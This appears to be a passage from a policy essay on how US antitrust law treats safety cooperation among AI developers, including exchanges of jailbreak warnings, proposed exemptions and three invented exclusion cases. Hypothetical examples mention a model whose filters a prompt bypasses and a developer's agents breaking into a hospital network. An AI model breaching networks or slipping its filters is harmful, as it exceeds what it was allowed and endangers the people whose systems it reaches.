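Release dates are different because sharing them can weaken competition. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in March and learns from Google that its competing model won't be ready until September. OpenAI can now keep its prices high for six months, or spend another three months on the model without fear of losing customers. Some of that extra time might go into safety testing, but OpenAI's customers would wait longer for a better product.

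An agreement on the pace of development goes further, because it directly limits what the companies produce. Mondaq makes this distinction and puts discussions of model capabilities, training investment and release timing closer to what the law forbids. Holland & Knight suggests that developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

Some safety findings include commercial details. A developer might warn others, "Our next model, due in March, can break into most company networks, and this prompt gets past its filters." The recipients need the prompt and perhaps the kind of attack, but not the launch date. A lawyer or an independent clearinghouse could remove the commercial details before sending the warning on.

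The 2014 statement also gives only limited legal protection. It explains how two agencies intend to enforce the law, but it doesn't bind judges, state governments or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection because it exempts exchanges of cyber-threat information from the antitrust laws. But the Act has an expiry date, so a group relying on it has to check that it is still in force. It is also unclear whether a model that will explain how to grow a pathogen counts as a cyber threat.

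### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said in September that his company could work on safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver, and compared this to cooperation among airlines (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

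The best argument for an exemption is that a developer slowing down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. If all the leading developers agreed to slow down, none would lose customers to the others, but section 1 makes such an agreement legally risky for them.

Officials from both parties were unconvinced:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, who chairs the FTC, suspects the developers of trying to protect themselves from competition. He said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".
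- **Stanley Woodward**, the Justice Department official then in charge of its antitrust division, thinks current law leaves enough room for safety work. He offered a meeting to any developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. He also thinks companies can make safe products without coordinating.
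- **Lina Khan**, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, says that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and apply to AI like anything else.

Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that developers have shown they won't put safety first on their own. One panellist opposed asking officials to weigh safety against lost competition, because the Supreme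 Court may have ruled that out in *Professional Engineers* and competition officials aren't experts in AI safety. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for open coordination.

Kanter and Woodward are probably right about jailbreak warnings, which developers already exchange. Their argument doesn't help a developer that wants a joint slowdown, because after *Professional Engineers* it couldn't defend the slowdown in court by arguing that competition had become too dangerous. A public authority would have to permit it. If Congress is willing to do that, it could also set the limit for every developer itself, so competitors wouldn't need to negotiate with one another.

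Narrower forms of protection are already available or under discussion. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages these groups may have to pay. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can give stronger protection to a voluntary agreement among competitors that the president initiates, if the attorney general finds that national defence requires it and that no less restrictive option would work. President Trump has used Section 708 for munitions and nuclear energy in his second term, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. He is unlikely to use it for an AI slowdown, since he has called the fears behind such a slowdown a hoax.

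Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. As reported, it would cover warnings but not an agreement to slow down or shut out a competitor.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that developers using an exemption from competition law be required to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk tests. This would reduce the danger that cooperation leaves customers with fewer choices, but the public would depend heavily on the tests being right.

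### Has the Justice Department issued new guidance?

The Justice Department does not appear to have published new guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers. Early in 2026, the department and the FTC began work on replacing the guidelines from 2000, and they invited comments until 24 April (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In September, Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the cyber-threat guidance for AI. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

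The Department of Justice issued a nine-page memo on AI on 3 December, but it covers a different subject. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as advice on how companies should control their own AI and avoid breaking existing laws.

A group could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The group would describe its plan, and the department would say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats, and it relied on that letter when it wrote the 2014 statement. No such letter for AI developers seems to be public. To get one, a group would have to show the department its exclusion rule, which would be useful even if the reply took months.

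### Three invented cases

Suppose the six largest American developers form a group that exchanges jailbreak warnings and test sets. It then considers three different exclusions.

| Question | Refusing entry to an open-weight developer | Expelling a member for hiding an incident | Agreeing not to sell model access to a named competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit essential to compete? | Only if customers insist on membership | Probably not, since urgent warnings continue | Perhaps, if no outside model is as good |
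| Objective criteria? | Only if they also cover members' open-weight models | Yes | No |
| Notice and hearing? | Written reasons, but no appeal | Yes | No |
| No wider than its purpose? | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Likely result | Uncertain | Probably lawful | Probably illegal |

#### The open-weight developer

The group rejects an applicant for publishing its model weights. This reason is respectable because members who learn of a jailbreak can repair the models on their own servers within days, but the applicant can't repair copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. If details of the jailbreak leaked, those copies would stay exposed.

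The members also have a commercial reason to exclude a developer that publishes its weights, since free models take their customers. A court would look at whether they apply the same rule to themselves. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so if Google belonged to the group, the applicant could fairly ask why open weights disqualify only newcomers. An internal email in which a member complained about the applicant's prices would hurt the members' case much more, because the *Associated Press* ruling did not allow members to consider competition at all.

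The exclusion is also wider than it needs to be. The group could admit the applicant and send it everything except the working details of attacks that it can't repair. If the group still wanted to refuse, it should at least sell its test sets to outsiders and make sure no customer treats membership as a safety certificate. Otherwise the applicant could end up like Radiant, with a product that is safe enough to sell but that nobody will buy.

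#### The member that hid an incident

Suppose a member discovers that its agents broke into a hospital's network and tells no one for five months, although the group's published rules require a report within 30 days of discovery. An outside auditor establishes the facts, and an independent panel hears the member's answer. The group then expels the member for a year but continues to send it urgent warnings.

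This expulsion looks easier to defend than the one in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, because Pacific, the member expelled in that case, had no hearing. The members here have more market power than the hundred stationery shops in that case, but the expelled developer can still train models and sell them to anyone. A court can also accept the rule's purpose without deciding whether competition is dangerous, because members can't rely on an exchange if some members conceal what they know.

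The group could still ruin its case by enforcing the rule unevenly. For example, another member might have hidden a similar break-in the year before and received only a reminder. If the difference was that the expelled developer had just launched a cheaper model, the independent panel and careful procedure would not help much.

#### The named competitor

The six members agree not to sell model access to a seventh developer, which they suspect of distillation. Each member could probably refuse on its own. Their agreement, however, removes the chance that one of them will sell anyway, a chance that competition law tries to preserve. The seventh developer loses access to every leading American model at once, on the members' suspicion and without a chance to respond.

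The developers might argue that they are only stopping theft. American dress designers tried this defence in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), after agreeing not to sell to any shop that stocked copies of their dresses. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was too, because companies can't set up their own private court to punish offenders. A safety argument would do no better after *Professional Engineers*.

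The members have several lawful ways to pursue the same aim. They can exchange the technical signs of distillation and let each company decide what to do about its own accounts. Any of them can sue for breach of its terms. They can also jointly ask the US government to put the seventh developer on the Entity List. Officials would then examine the evidence and decide, and the six companies would need to agree only on what to ask for.
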